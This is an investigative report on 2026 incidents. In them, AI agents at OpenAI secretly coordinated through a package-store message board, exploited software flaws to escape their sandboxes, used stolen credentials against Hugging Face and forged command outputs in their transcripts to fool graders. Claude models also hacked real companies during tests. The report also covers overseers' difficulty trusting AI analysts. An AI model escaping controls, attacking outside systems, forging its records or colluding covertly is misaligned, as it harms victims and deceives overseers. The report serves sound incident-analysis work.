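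The result applies only to messages on one board. Frequent writers are most likely to appear in a random sample, so the set could be missing a fair number of agents that only read the board or rarely wrote to it. It would also miss any agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the messages that agents exchanged through Artifactory. The investigators found this figure plausible but did not check it carefully. Agents also shared files outside Artifactory, such as through Hugging Face datasets.

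### What the larger set changed

After the first visit, the investigators wrote that they could draw no confident conclusions. After the second, they understood the agents' reasoning better but were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination had been. With the final set of records, they could match writers with readers and so work out who had started a project and who had joined it.

The transcripts also cleared up some basic misunderstandings. The investigators had thought that "PHASEONE", a term that appeared all over the board, referred to a stage of a large joint project, but it was part of an agent's name. They had also been unsure whether each name consistently belonged to one agent, since any agent could post under any name. Once they could trace nearly every message to the transcript that produced it, they found that names were usually reliable, with occasional cases of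 mistaken identity. An investigator with only the board's contents could have mistaken one busy agent for several, or several for one.

The most important new finding was that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. An earlier search for deception had missed this behaviour. The investigators found it partly because they had more data, but also because they followed up the earlier search's results and then ran a new search specifically for tampering.

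They did not repeat all their earlier work on the final set. Some findings still rest on 10 to 30 transcripts, including the finding that no agent appeared to regard hacking Hugging Face as an intended part of its task. If 10% of transcripts showed such a belief, a random sample of 30 would contain no example about 4% of the time, and a sample of 10 would contain none about 35% of the time. The finding is therefore good evidence that the belief was not common, but only weak evidence that it did not occur occasionally.

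### Gaps and clocks

Even a transcript from the right agent can be incomplete. An agent's environment sometimes reset, which returned its memory to an earlier state and removed its recent activity from the transcript, but messages it had already posted stayed on the board. Two of the sampled messages came from an agent that, after a reset, reasoned about finding messages from itself that it did not remember sending.

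Other transcripts stop too early. Three sampled messages were posted between half an hour and three and a half hours after their agents' transcripts ended, although in one case a background script may have kept running after its agent stopped. Allowing for such losses, the investigators estimated that their transcripts covered a bit over 90% of activity on the board. A separate estimate, based on the length of resets, suggested that resets had removed 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after the agents found the board.

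The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. OpenAI supplied only approximate start and end times, which makes it hard to show that one agent copied another. The investigators found points where an agent had learned the time, for example by checking its computer's clock, and estimated the times in between. They tested this method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting them from their neighbours. The typical error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of predictions fell within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the test is weak evidence of accuracy in stretches where they were rare. An argument that depends on the timing of two events a few minutes apart requires a time from another log.

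### Forged outputs

On 9 July agents began sharing ways to make a command's recorded output differ from its real output. By 11 July they could make a transcript show one command while the machine ran another. They wrongly believed the scorer would read their transcripts, and they wanted to convince it that they had passed their tests in the intended way. The investigators found little sign that the agents meant to deceive people.

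In one small trial, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". At least 96 transcripts (7%) contain such forgeries, and Wijk and colleagues believe the true number is somewhat higher. Their search missed a forgery by the agent that founded the main board.

OpenAI's report is more reassuring. OpenAI acknowledges that models sometimes tried to tamper with their outputs or message logs, but says no attempt it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". The report draws partly on the inquiry.

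Both statements can be true if they concern different things. A transcript stores whatever the system sends back to the agent. When an agent forged an output, the system sent back the false text, the transcript recorded it accurately, and nobody altered the log afterwards. But someone reading the transcript to learn what the computer did would be misled, and a grader might be too. If OpenAI meant this, its statement is correct but gives little assurance that the transcripts show what the computer did.

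OpenAI's monitors may instead read a separate log, made at a point the agents could not reach. The investigators guessed otherwise. They thought that if OpenAI had used a model to check how agents passed, that model would have read the same kind of transcript the investigators read. A third possibility is that OpenAI did not count these trials among the attempts it had observed. To settle the question, someone would have to compare each forged output in a few of the 96 transcripts with a record, made outside the sandbox, of what the machine ran. Neither report includes such a comparison.

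There are some reasons to keep using the transcripts as evidence. To forge an output, an agent had to take preparatory steps, which appear in its transcript. The technique also didn't let agents read real outputs while keeping them out of the transcript. Attempts to rewrite earlier parts of a transcript apparently failed, because the agents could reach only local copies that OpenAI did not rely on. Subtler forgeries might have escaped notice, but the investigators would then have expected to find some moderately ambitious ones too, and they found only trials.

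The agents also showed no interest in falsifying their chain of thought, and a search found no signs that they had. The transcripts are therefore better evidence of what the agents saw and thought than of what their computers did. An investigator should also want a network log or the victim's records to establish what the computers did, particularly from 9 July onwards.

### AI analysts

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If the average were two million, 1,300 transcripts would contain about two billion words, and one person reading full time at 250 words a minute would need about 65 years to finish them. AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading instead and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators then checked selected passages and messages.

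One of these AI analysts left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, but only three to six were real. The investigators wrote that a reasonable human with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most such errors.

The errors may also be biased, because GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents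 on the message board had approved the change. The investigators worried that such analysts had made the agents look more honest than they were, and perhaps more impressive and better coordinated.

Some readers raised a deeper objection when the inquiry appeared. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, as the model behind about 5% of the agents. If such models were covertly helping one another, one of them could not be trusted to analyze the records, and the method would fail in the case an inquiry most needs to detect. The investigators conceded much of this. They noticed no lies but were not confident that they would have caught one, and they pointed out that reading about agents colluding might make an analyst model more inclined to collude.

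Their defence was that a similar inquiry without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. The arithmetic above supports this, and three people could hardly have managed it with more time. But this doesn't justify relying on one of the models under investigation, because other AI analysts could have been used. A model from another developer might share fewer of its tendencies, though OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system read its confidential transcripts. Investigators can also hide known examples of misconduct in the material and count how many the analysts report, which would help show how much to trust a search that finds nothing.

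The dependence on GPT-5.6 Sol affects some findings more than others. When an analyst cites a passage of reasoning, or the action that wrote a message, a person can look it up in the transcript. The findings that outputs were forged and that the attack happened do not depend on the analyst's honesty. Findings that something was rare or absent do depend on it, because nobody can look up what an analyst left out. These include the findings that agents seldom tried to deceive people and that none of them went beyond small trials in forging their records.

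## Establishing that a technical control was circumvented

Most of the evidence that agents got past a barrier comes from settings and logs kept outside the sandbox, which agents find harder to forge than the outputs in their own transcripts. An investigator can use them to answer five questions, in this order:

1. Was there a control? The network configuration should show a specific barrier. A sentence in the prompt telling the agent that it has no internet access is not one.
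2. Was it working at the time? Settings show what the engineers wanted, but a log of a refused attempt shows that the barrier was actually on.
3. Was it meant to stop this action? The answer is in the design documents and in the access rules for that particular task.
4. Did the agent get past it? The best records come from the far side of the barrier, such as the logs of the company the agent reached.
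5. Did the agent know? This depends on what it reasoned beforehand and on what it did after a refusal.

The agent circumvented that control only if the answer to each of the first four questions is "yes". A "no" to the last question means only that it did so unknowingly.

OpenAI has said that its barriers in the July case were meant to prevent uncontrolled outbound traffic, block prohibited destinations and identify which model had made each request. The rules differed between tasks, and some allowed web browsing through a separate service, so the same web request could be a breach in one sandbox and permitted in another. Both kinds of request occurred on the evening of 26 May.

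Several blocked attempts show that the barrier was working. The most useful was on 9 July, when OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent that later got out through a flaw in Artifactory, the package store. So the barrier was on, it was meant to stop that connection, and the agent got past it. The block is also good evidence that the agent knew about the barrier, even without a passage of its reasoning to confirm it. Outside the barrier, Hugging Face's own records contained Artifactory's network name.

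### Four cases that reports often merge

People say that an AI "escaped" or "broke out" in at least four different situations.

| Case | State of the barrier | Example | Circumvention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No barrier | The developer or tester gave the access on purpose | Claude Mythos 5 in a British test with internet access | No |
| Misconfigured barrier | Someone intended a barrier, but it was off or did not cover the route | Claude models in four tests that should have been offline | No |
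| Permitted function, unforeseen use | The barrier was working and allowed the action | The notes that OpenAI's agents left in May | No |
| Exploited flaw | The barrier was working and would have stopped the action but for a fault in the software | The agents' later route to the internet through Artifactory | Yes |

Two tests help distinguish a misconfigured barrier from an exploited software flaw. The barrier was misconfigured if the action would have failed under the settings the operator intended. The agent exploited a flaw if the action would have failed had the software worked as its maker designed it.

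Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an incident in which a model did not have to circumvent any control to reach the internet. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet, but the institute's test had deliberately given the model internet access.

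The agents' message board at OpenAI began as an unforeseen use of a permitted function. In May the agents used their own login, and Artifactory accepted the files as it was designed to. The board of 8 July needed only the permissions for installing packages. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and put them in separate sandboxes, but Wijk and colleagues understood that Artifactory isn't explicitly designed to keep its users apart. No working control separated the agents within Artifactory. The board is therefore evidence of coordination but not, by itself, of circumvention.

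By contrast, the agents' routes to the internet and to administrator rights both relied on flaws that made Artifactory grant requests it should have refused, so these steps count as circumvention.

Stolen credentials are harder to place on the scale. When an agent logs in with a password that someone else has exposed, the software works as designed and nobody has misconfigured it. But a login check exists to keep out everyone except the account's owner, so it is fair to say the agent circumvented it. This applies to the Hugging Face users' credentials that agents found in a public dataset on 10 July, but not to the shared login from May, which belonged to the agents.

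Misconfiguration may also have contributed to the July case. ToolsLib (2026) reported that JFrog's release notes link the most serious combination of the flaws to Anonymous Access, a setting that lets people use Artifactory without logging in. The setting is off by default, and JFrog advises against it for live systems. OpenAI's chronology records agents obtaining anonymous access tokens on 9 July and reading part of the store without a login on 19 July, so OpenAI had apparently allowed some access of this kind. This may have resulted from the early July repairs, which took the shared login away from agents that still had to install packages. Such a setting makes an attack easier, but by itself it should only have let agents read packages. They still needed the flaws to reach the internet or become administrators.

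### Why JFrog's confirmation is strong evidence

OpenAI had an obvious reason to blame unknown flaws, since a developer looks less careless if its barrier had a fault nobody knew about than if it left a connection open. OpenAI's word alone would therefore be weak evidence for that explanation.

JFrog sells Artifactory and had an interest in avoiding the embarrassment of admitting to serious flaws in it. Yet JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) confirmed that the flaws were previously unknown and that agents could use them to gain unintended internet access. According to OpenAI, it and JFrog also worked together to reproduce the flaws and check the fixes.

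Reproducing the attack is the most valuable part. JFrog has the source code and can run a clean copy of its own product. If the attack works there, the fault is in the software and not just in one customer's settings. OpenAI's logs would have been less direct evidence of this.

JFrog also committed itself publicly by releasing fixes to all its customers, who can compare the old and new versions. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65925* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists several affected release lines for one of the flaws published that July. The flaw let a user with only reading rights make Artifactory fetch addresses it should not have and return the response, which is the kind of access OpenAI described. NCSC's *Kwetsbaarheden verholpen in JFrog Artifactory* (2026), an advisory from the Dutch government's cybersecurity centre, cites OpenAI's incident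 post. These entries add little independent confirmation, because such agencies mostly relay what the vendor tells them, but they make the claim specific enough for another customer to refute.

A vendor's statement is much better evidence about its own code than about a customer's incident. JFrog's statement establishes that the flaws existed, but the evidence that agents used them on a particular night still comes from OpenAI and the victims. JFrog also works with OpenAI regularly, and its post promotes the speed of its repairs. In an update on 5 August, JFrog wrote that OpenAI had been running "a fully patched system" less than two days after the first security event. If that refers to early July, the system was patched only against the flaws known at the time, since agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

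### The Claude incidents

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar. It searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and reported three incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts the search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe.

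All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. An outside company, Irregular, built the test environments. Anthropic told Claude in the prompts that it had no internet access, but the two companies had misunderstood each other and the machines were online. The prompts set no limits on where Claude could look.

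| Model | What it did to real systems | Whether it noticed signs that they were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside machines installed, then used a security company's leaked credentials to enter its database | Yes, but it soon decided that it was in a simulation, and carried on |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target and extracted data; in one run it also deleted a user's account | Yes, but it assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and carried on |
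| An internal research model | Broke into one outside system after its own target had shut down | It tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica; later it recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Gained administrator access to an outside machine and read one person's personal information | Hardly; about 1% of its reasoning passages raised the possibility |

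The early Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It recognised this and tried to abandon the task, but another misconfiguration stopped the command from working. It tried seven more times during the run.

On the scale above, these were misconfigured barriers. Anthropic drew the same contrast in July, saying that OpenAI's models had exploited a new vulnerability while Claude had gone online through "an open path". Once online, however, Claude got past real companies' controls, partly by exploiting weak passwords. A report should therefore classify each barrier separately and name its owner, because Claude circumvented technical controls on some of the victims' systems but not in the test environment.

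In its first account, Anthropic also suggested that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems were simulated. It judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developers intend.

Anthropic revised that judgement on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It had found two kinds of misalignment. In biased reasoning, a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue the task. Recklessness is a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

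The evidence is clearest for Mythos 5. Early in its run, the model observed that part of the package registry "smells like the REAL internet", but one step later it concluded that it was probably in a simulation. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each tool output from the incident, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly reached that conclusion in about 1% of its actions. This comparison overstates the difference somewhat, because the fresh copies had to answer the question, while the original model could ignore it, and did in 27% of its actions. But it described the outputs as part of the simulation in another 72%, so inattention can't be the whole explanation.

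Anthropic then added evidence that the registry was real and reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package. The share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. If the model had been acting this way because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it do so less often. Only telling the model outright that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns. The model seems to have needed near certainty that it was doing harm before it would stop.

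Opus 4.7 correctly identified the company as real but was mistaken about having permission to access its system. When Anthropic interrupted the model's transcript with questions, it answered 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the system. When Anthropic asked who had authorised it, the model always conceded that it had no permission to attack a real company's live system.

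Reruns also weakened the most encouraging finding from July. Anthropic had taken some comfort that its internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped by itself after recognising a real company. When rerun from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It might have stopped later, but its restraint in the actual incident may have been luck.

Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercises. But the incidents show that an investigator can't establish what an agent knew by quoting its statement that it thought it was in a simulation. The investigator has to check that statement against the evidence the agent had seen and, if the model is still available, against what it does when that evidence changes.

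CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies in a "first known breakout". Both developers confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems. The confirmations show that the models reached places they should not have, but "breakout" could describe any of the four cases. Without the test environments' settings and logs, an investigator should not count either incident as circumvention of a sandbox.

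### The objection that these are ordinary security failures

McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, called the OpenAI case "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and argued that the cybersecurity fundamentals of the past three decades still decide the outcome. McKerchar drew the same lesson from Anthropic's incidents.

This objection is consistent with the claim of circumvention, which requires a working barrier and a way past it, whether or not human attackers use the same weaknesses. It also explains a lot about how the agents succeeded. Human intruders also use shared logins, exposed credentials, applications that require no login, and published operating-system flaws like the one through which agents took over a machine on 19 July. OpenAI concluded that agents working together "do not rewrite the rules of security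 intrusions", and it still recommends isolation, minimal permissions and strong authentication.

The objection fits the Claude incidents best, because Anthropic believes they would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It fits the July case less well, because nobody can patch a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. A second, independent barrier might still have held, and OpenAI is now adding one.

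INCIBE's entry rates the Artifactory flaw it describes as medium in severity, at 6.5 out of 10, but this general score doesn't account for how a particular customer uses the software. At OpenAI, Artifactory was one of the few services that an offline sandbox could reach, so a flaw that made it fetch outside addresses could open the whole sandbox.

The objection does not explain why there was an attacker. An ordinary intrusion begins with a person who wants to get in. Here the agents that the developers were testing went looking for weaknesses, and OpenAI's agents did so although their instructions restricted them to one specified flaw in a different program. One of them reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A weakness in a network explains why an agent's search for a way out succeeded, but not why the agent was searching or why it kept going after a refusal.

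Analysts quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* said that neither company's hacks would have happened without prompting. That is probably true, since all the models were taking hacking tests. But Anthropic's reruns show that the behaviour also depended on more than the hacking task and the open connection. When Anthropic replayed the Opus 4.7 incident unchanged, the model took some action against the real company's site in about 69% of reruns. A notice on the site that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23%, mostly harmless reading, and a firmer note in the model's instructions reduced it to zero. The task was still a hacking exercise and the site was equally reachable each time, so neither explains the difference.

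AI agents also differ from most human attackers in their persistence. JFrog put the computing time behind the whole OpenAI chain of events at 3 million GPU hours, where one GPU hour is one specialised chip running for an hour. Some defences are adequate only because human attackers get bored or run out of money, and OpenAI now advises other organisations to stop relying on those limits.

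## Establishing that the agents communicated and worked together

OpenAI's agents did not circumvent any technical control by leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, so the notes are evidence only of coordination. An investigator has to show that the agents communicated, that they acted on what they learned from one another, and that they used a channel OpenAI had not provided for that communication.

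The use of an unapproved channel is the easier part of the claim to establish. In some runs, OpenAI gives its models a collaboration tool that lets agents on the same task delegate work and exchange messages. In most runs, OpenAI says it intends agents to stay isolated. In July, agents with different tasks wrote to one another through a store for software packages, which was plainly outside that arrangement. OpenAI believes the habit grew out of training with several agents, but training agents to use one channel does not give them permission to build another. One agent that found this channel called it "a covert mailbox among agents", so it seems to have noticed that something was irregular.

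### From stray files to joint results

Proving contact is harder because "coordination" can mean anything from one agent forgetting a file to several agents working on a joint project. The table lists the evidence from weakest to strongest.

| What happened | Proof it needs | Case at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| An agent left a trace | The file, and the action that created it | The file left by accident on 8 May |
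| An agent left a message | The text, and reasoning that treats it as meant for others | The request of 12 May for a missing file |
| Another agent read it | The same text in the reader's transcript | Agents finding such notes on 13 May |
| The reader replied | An answer that depends on what the question said | A July reply that corrected another agent's request for an exploit |
| The reader changed its behaviour | Its plan before and after reading | Agents pausing during the attack on Hugging Face because another agent asked them to |
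| Agents divided the work | Different agents taking different parts by agreement | Copies with the same task splitting up a search for weaknesses |
| The group got a result that no single agent could | A reason why one agent could not have got it, or a trial of agents working alone | Information about the scorer, which ran only after an agent had shut down |

Stray traces are far more common than messages. The part of Artifactory that held the main board contained about 20 million entries when OpenAI copied it. Only about 1.2 million began with the letters that agents used to mark a message, and most of those were pieces of files. Wijk and colleagues examined the entries without those letters with an OpenAI researcher and saw no intentional communication, although a sample suggested that over 90% came from agents cheating on cybersecurity tasks. Counting every entry as a message would overstate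 the number of messages by a factor of more than 200.

An agent can leave a message for another agent without intending to. OpenAI found that channels often began when an agent saved a note outside its sandbox, usually as memory for itself. Another agent came across the note and realised that the service where it was saved could carry messages. In such a case, the first agent's transcript would show no attempt at contact, so the investigator also needs the transcript of the agent that found the note.

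A reply is good evidence that agents communicated when it closely fits the question. In one case, an agent asked another to share an exploit that it said it had. The second agent replied that its exploit was for something else, but offered to review the first agent's work if it sent certain details. The second agent almost certainly read the question, because its reply corrected a mistake in it.

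### Copies can agree without contact

The main rival explanation is that the agents acted alike without communicating. Copies of one model have the same knowledge and habits, so when they get stuck on similar tasks they may well have the same idea. With enough agents, even an odd idea is likely to occur to several of them. An idea that occurs to one agent in 200 will occur to about six out of 1,200, and a log of their actions could look like evidence of a shared plan.

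In July, agents did sometimes arrive at the same idea separately. Agents started two message boards on 8 July, and the founder of the one that became popular did not know about the other. At least three agents also seem to have worked out how to forge a command's output before the agent whose method spread through the popular board did.

Agents can also act alike because something outside the group affects them all. Many of the agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts, which they could have learned as easily from the published paper on ExploitGym as from one another. Many runs also ended together early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an external process probably killed them, partly because they saw no agents discussing a moment when many of them would run out of budget together. An outsider with only the network logs might have taken the simultaneous endings for an organised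 withdrawal.

The agents' own opinions don't settle whether they communicated and worked together. The agent that founded the main board apparently concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, when others had actually found its messages and copied them.

Some agents invented personal mailboxes independently, and others copied the idea. By the evening of 9 July the list of messages was so long that it was awkward to read. At 21:13 an agent called AIC71C set up a mailbox, a separate place where others could leave messages for it, and announced it on the board, but nobody ever used it.

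About five hours later, an agent called 23619E had the same problem and the same idea. Wijk and colleagues believe it had not copied AIC71C, because in its reasoning, which they published in paraphrase, it considered introducing a new convention. It tried to answer another agent through that agent's mailbox, found that there wasn't one, and posted its answer on the main list.

About eight hours later, H3BLOSC also opened a mailbox. Seven minutes after that, another agent looked inside it, reasoned that the new convention would save it from reading the whole list, and opened its own. That mailbox eventually collected 124 entries. This is the earliest clear case of copying that the investigators found.

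Counting mailboxes would treat these four agents alike, but the records establish copying only for the last one. H3BLOSC may have copied the idea or come up with it independently.

### Following a message to its reader

An investigator can exclude independent invention by following a single message through the records:

1. Find the action in the writer's transcript that posted the message.
2. Find the place in the reader's transcript where the same text appears.
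3. Compare what the reader planned just before that with what it did afterwards.
4. Check that the new action depends on some detail that the reader could have got only from the message.

One July exchange meets almost all of these conditions. An agent found that the sandbox it had broken into gave it access to an email account. It considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, worried that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access), and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent read the request and vetoed it. The first agent then reasoned, "Clear VETO, do not email", and seems to have dropped the idea.

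Here the records cover the request, the reading, the reply and the changed plan. The weak point is that the first agent already had doubts, so it might have decided against the email anyway.

A handover on 9 July is better evidence of influence. About ten hours after the main board began, a new agent announced that it had exactly the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes. After reading them, the new agent reasoned that the founder had already inspected a certain piece of source code, so it did not need to do so itself. Two copies of one model with the same task should tend to take the same steps if they work separately, but this copy skipped a step because of what the other had told it.

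Signed messages are further proof that the agents communicated. On the morning of 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted response. Agents then began attaching cryptographic signatures to important messages. To check a signature, an agent needs the signer's public key, a long random string that it could not guess. Several agents checked signatures successfully. One of them announced that it had done so and was holding off, so it must have read the signer's key. However, another agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

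Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to follow messages in bulk. For each long stretch of a transcript, the model picked out the five most important messages the agent wrote and the ten most important it read. It counted a reading only if the agent did something with the message, and scored from 1 to 5 how much the agent changed what it was doing. The investigators then matched the two lists to build a collection of messages with known writers and readers. The scores are an AI model's judgement, and an agent that changed course after reading a message may have done so for another reason.

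### The turn to Hugging Face

On 11 July, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%, after one agent reproduced another's exploit against a Hugging Face worker and posted it there. The higher figure refers to 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. That figure is consistent with a total of about 700 attackers among roughly 1,200 board users, because many of those users were not active at the time.

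"Taking part" is a broad category. It includes activities that only helped the attack, such as looking for exposed Hugging Face credentials, and some agents may have joined only briefly.

The agents are unlikely to have turned to Hugging Face independently. They had many different tasks and had started at different times, yet they moved to the same new target within hours of the same news. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If hardly any of those that never saw the board had gone after Hugging Face, there would be little doubt about the board's influence. But the inquiry could not make this comparison, because its transcripts came mostly from agents that had used the board.

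### Counting the messages

Three hours after the first message on the board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

Wijk and colleagues sorted the entries using search patterns that mainly matched the start of each entry. An entry that began with "ask" counted as a question, and one that began with "hold" or "assign" counted as coordination.

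| Kind of entry, 7 to 13 July | Number |
|---|---|
| Information or ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Coordination | 3,810 |
| Automated logs | 3,115 |
| Files | 5,161, in about 973,000 pieces |
| Unsorted entries | 75,169 |

The five kinds of message total 70,288, or 75,449 with the files. The investigators' figure of 63,363 "semantic messages" is the sum of the first three rows, so it leaves out coordination and automated logs. They think most of the unsorted entries are pieces of files, with perhaps a few thousand more messages among them.

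The total is fairly reliable, apart from the small part of the traffic that went through other channels. The breakdown by kind is less reliable, because AI agents wrote most of the patterns and the investigators did not inspect all of them in detail. The patterns also classify entries by form and ignore their meaning. In one message the investigators quote, an agent gives another an assignment but begins with the marker for a reply, so the published patterns would count it as information. The figure of 3,810 for coordination is therefore probably too low.

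Some narrower counts vary even more in quality. The investigators found 24,778 messages addressed to or from a named agent, and suspect that their strict rule missed many others. They counted 351 automatic reports from experiments on the scorer, but expect that most of these are false positives. One of the smallest counts is the best, because signatures can be checked with a test that gives a yes-or-no result. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had posted public keys and sent 429 signed messages, and an AI analyst tested the signatures against the keys.

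Estimates of what the messages were about are less certain. The investigators estimated that by the afternoon of 11 July, roughly 60% of the messages and files concerned the attack on Hugging Face. They used another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to sort the collection of matched messages by project. That collection held about 110,000 messages, more than the board itself, probably because it included failed posts and some duplicates, so it is useful for following changes in what the agents wrote about but not for counting messages. GPT-5.6 Terra also confused attempts to trick the scorer with attempts to tamper with transcripts, so the investigators merged the two categories.

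### How organised the group was

The agent that took over the founder's notes became an important organiser. It sent hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that came from it, directly or through other agents. The 95% interval for that share is 15% to 49%, so the organiser's reach was considerable, but the sample gives only a rough estimate of it. Some of the nine may not have carried out the work they received.

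The organiser's share of all assignments fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% on 11 July, as other coordinators became active. An AI analyst examined 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face in the busiest hour, and found that only 25 cited an assignment or a division of labour among their reasons for joining. Most of them seem to have joined without orders, as people in a crowd might react to news.

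Still, the agents divided the work. In one early message, the organiser said which parts of a system it was examining, suggested which parts another agent should take, and asked that agent to avoid duplicating work. Copies acting independently would tend to all examine the same parts.

The agents also developed rules for shared property. An agent could claim ownership of a file, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner was not responding. A teammate with a backup copy looked up what the group had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned, thanked the teammate, and left it in charge of the file.

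At other times the rules failed. One agent invited vetoes on a risky proposal but allowed only about 40 seconds for them. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite its request to hold. In a complaint published by OpenAI, an agent said that a peer was blocking its queue and had ignored its requests to pause. These disputes count against a single coordinated mind, but they are good evidence of contact, since agents unaware of one another would have had no reason to complain.

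### Whether the group achieved more than its members could

A lone agent, however capable, could not have produced one of the group's results. The scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its work and shut down, so no agent could watch the scorer and then use what it had seen. A group could do this if one agent left behind a small program that reported to the board.

Agents began trying this on 9 July. Several set off their own programs by accident and had to apologise for the false alarms. A few genuine reports followed, but most showed only that something had checked the answer. The organiser then revived the project and appointed agents to recruit volunteers that had little budget left. Early on 11 July, one volunteer, with technical help from at least half a dozen others, sent back the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

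The volunteers risked failing their own task if the program had a fault, and they would not be running to use the information. In more dangerous experiments, some agents tried to take down their own target program, the software they had to exploit, to find out whether an easier version would replace it. If none did, they could not get the original back. One agent received permission for such an experiment on condition that it accepted "permadeath".

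On 9 July an agent agreed to try something that might reset its environment or crash it permanently, and promised to report the result, but no report came. Over the next ten minutes other agents expressed growing alarm, concluded that the damage was permanent and warned everyone against repeating the test. The volunteer's transcript ends right after the experiment, so the group learned something from the test that the volunteer could no longer use.

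The volunteers often gave up less than these stories suggest. Many had almost used up their budgets, and others believed they had already ruined their chances of passing. Recruiters also pressured reluctant agents. Not every agent cooperated. The one that first proposed reporting on the scorer removed its own program minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its task too high.

Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several other milestones that even a very long-running single agent probably would not have reached. But they ran no experiments to find out how hard these milestones were, and they could not tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. OpenAI states more confidently that pooled work amplified the agents' capabilities "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone".

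The caution seems right, because the group failed at its main aim of finding a general way to fool the scorer it imagined. It also didn't need one, because within hours of the board's first message, agents had worked out how to derive the correct answers to their tasks, which OpenAI's real scorer would have accepted. Agents shared the answers on the board and then persuaded one another not to use them.

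It is harder to judge how much the group added to the attack on Hugging Face. The board clearly spread credentials and exploits and brought in hundreds of agents. But the agent that found the Hugging Face credentials on 10 July also found the first way to read data from the company's worker the next morning, so one agent could get quite far. A fair test would give the same model the same total computing budget with and without the board. The inquiry could not run this test because OpenAI had deactivated the model.

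### Other groups of agents

In late July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a smaller case in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same exercise. It explained how to reuse the accounts and materials it had left there, and later agents found and used them.

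*When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, a summary of AISI's technical report by the technology company Chaos Labs, describes how an agent exposed an access token, a long string that works like a password. Agents in separate runs found the token, took control of the same account and began using a shared repository as a message board. Two agents will not invent the same random token, so its reuse proves contact even without any record of their reasoning.

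The contact also extended from one developer's models to another's. Most of the unsanctioned actions came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, but according to Chaos Labs an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also found the token and used the inherited account. GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned actions in only one of its 35 runs, apparently this one. Finding the token may have led it to take those actions, although an agent already exploring the internet would also have been more likely to find a token.

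This channel was unapproved, since AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools and had not set up GitHub as a link between runs. The evidence shows that agents' behaviour changed, but nothing beyond that. Chaos Labs writes that the separate agents formed a "swarm", but it describes no division of labour or joint result like those at OpenAI.

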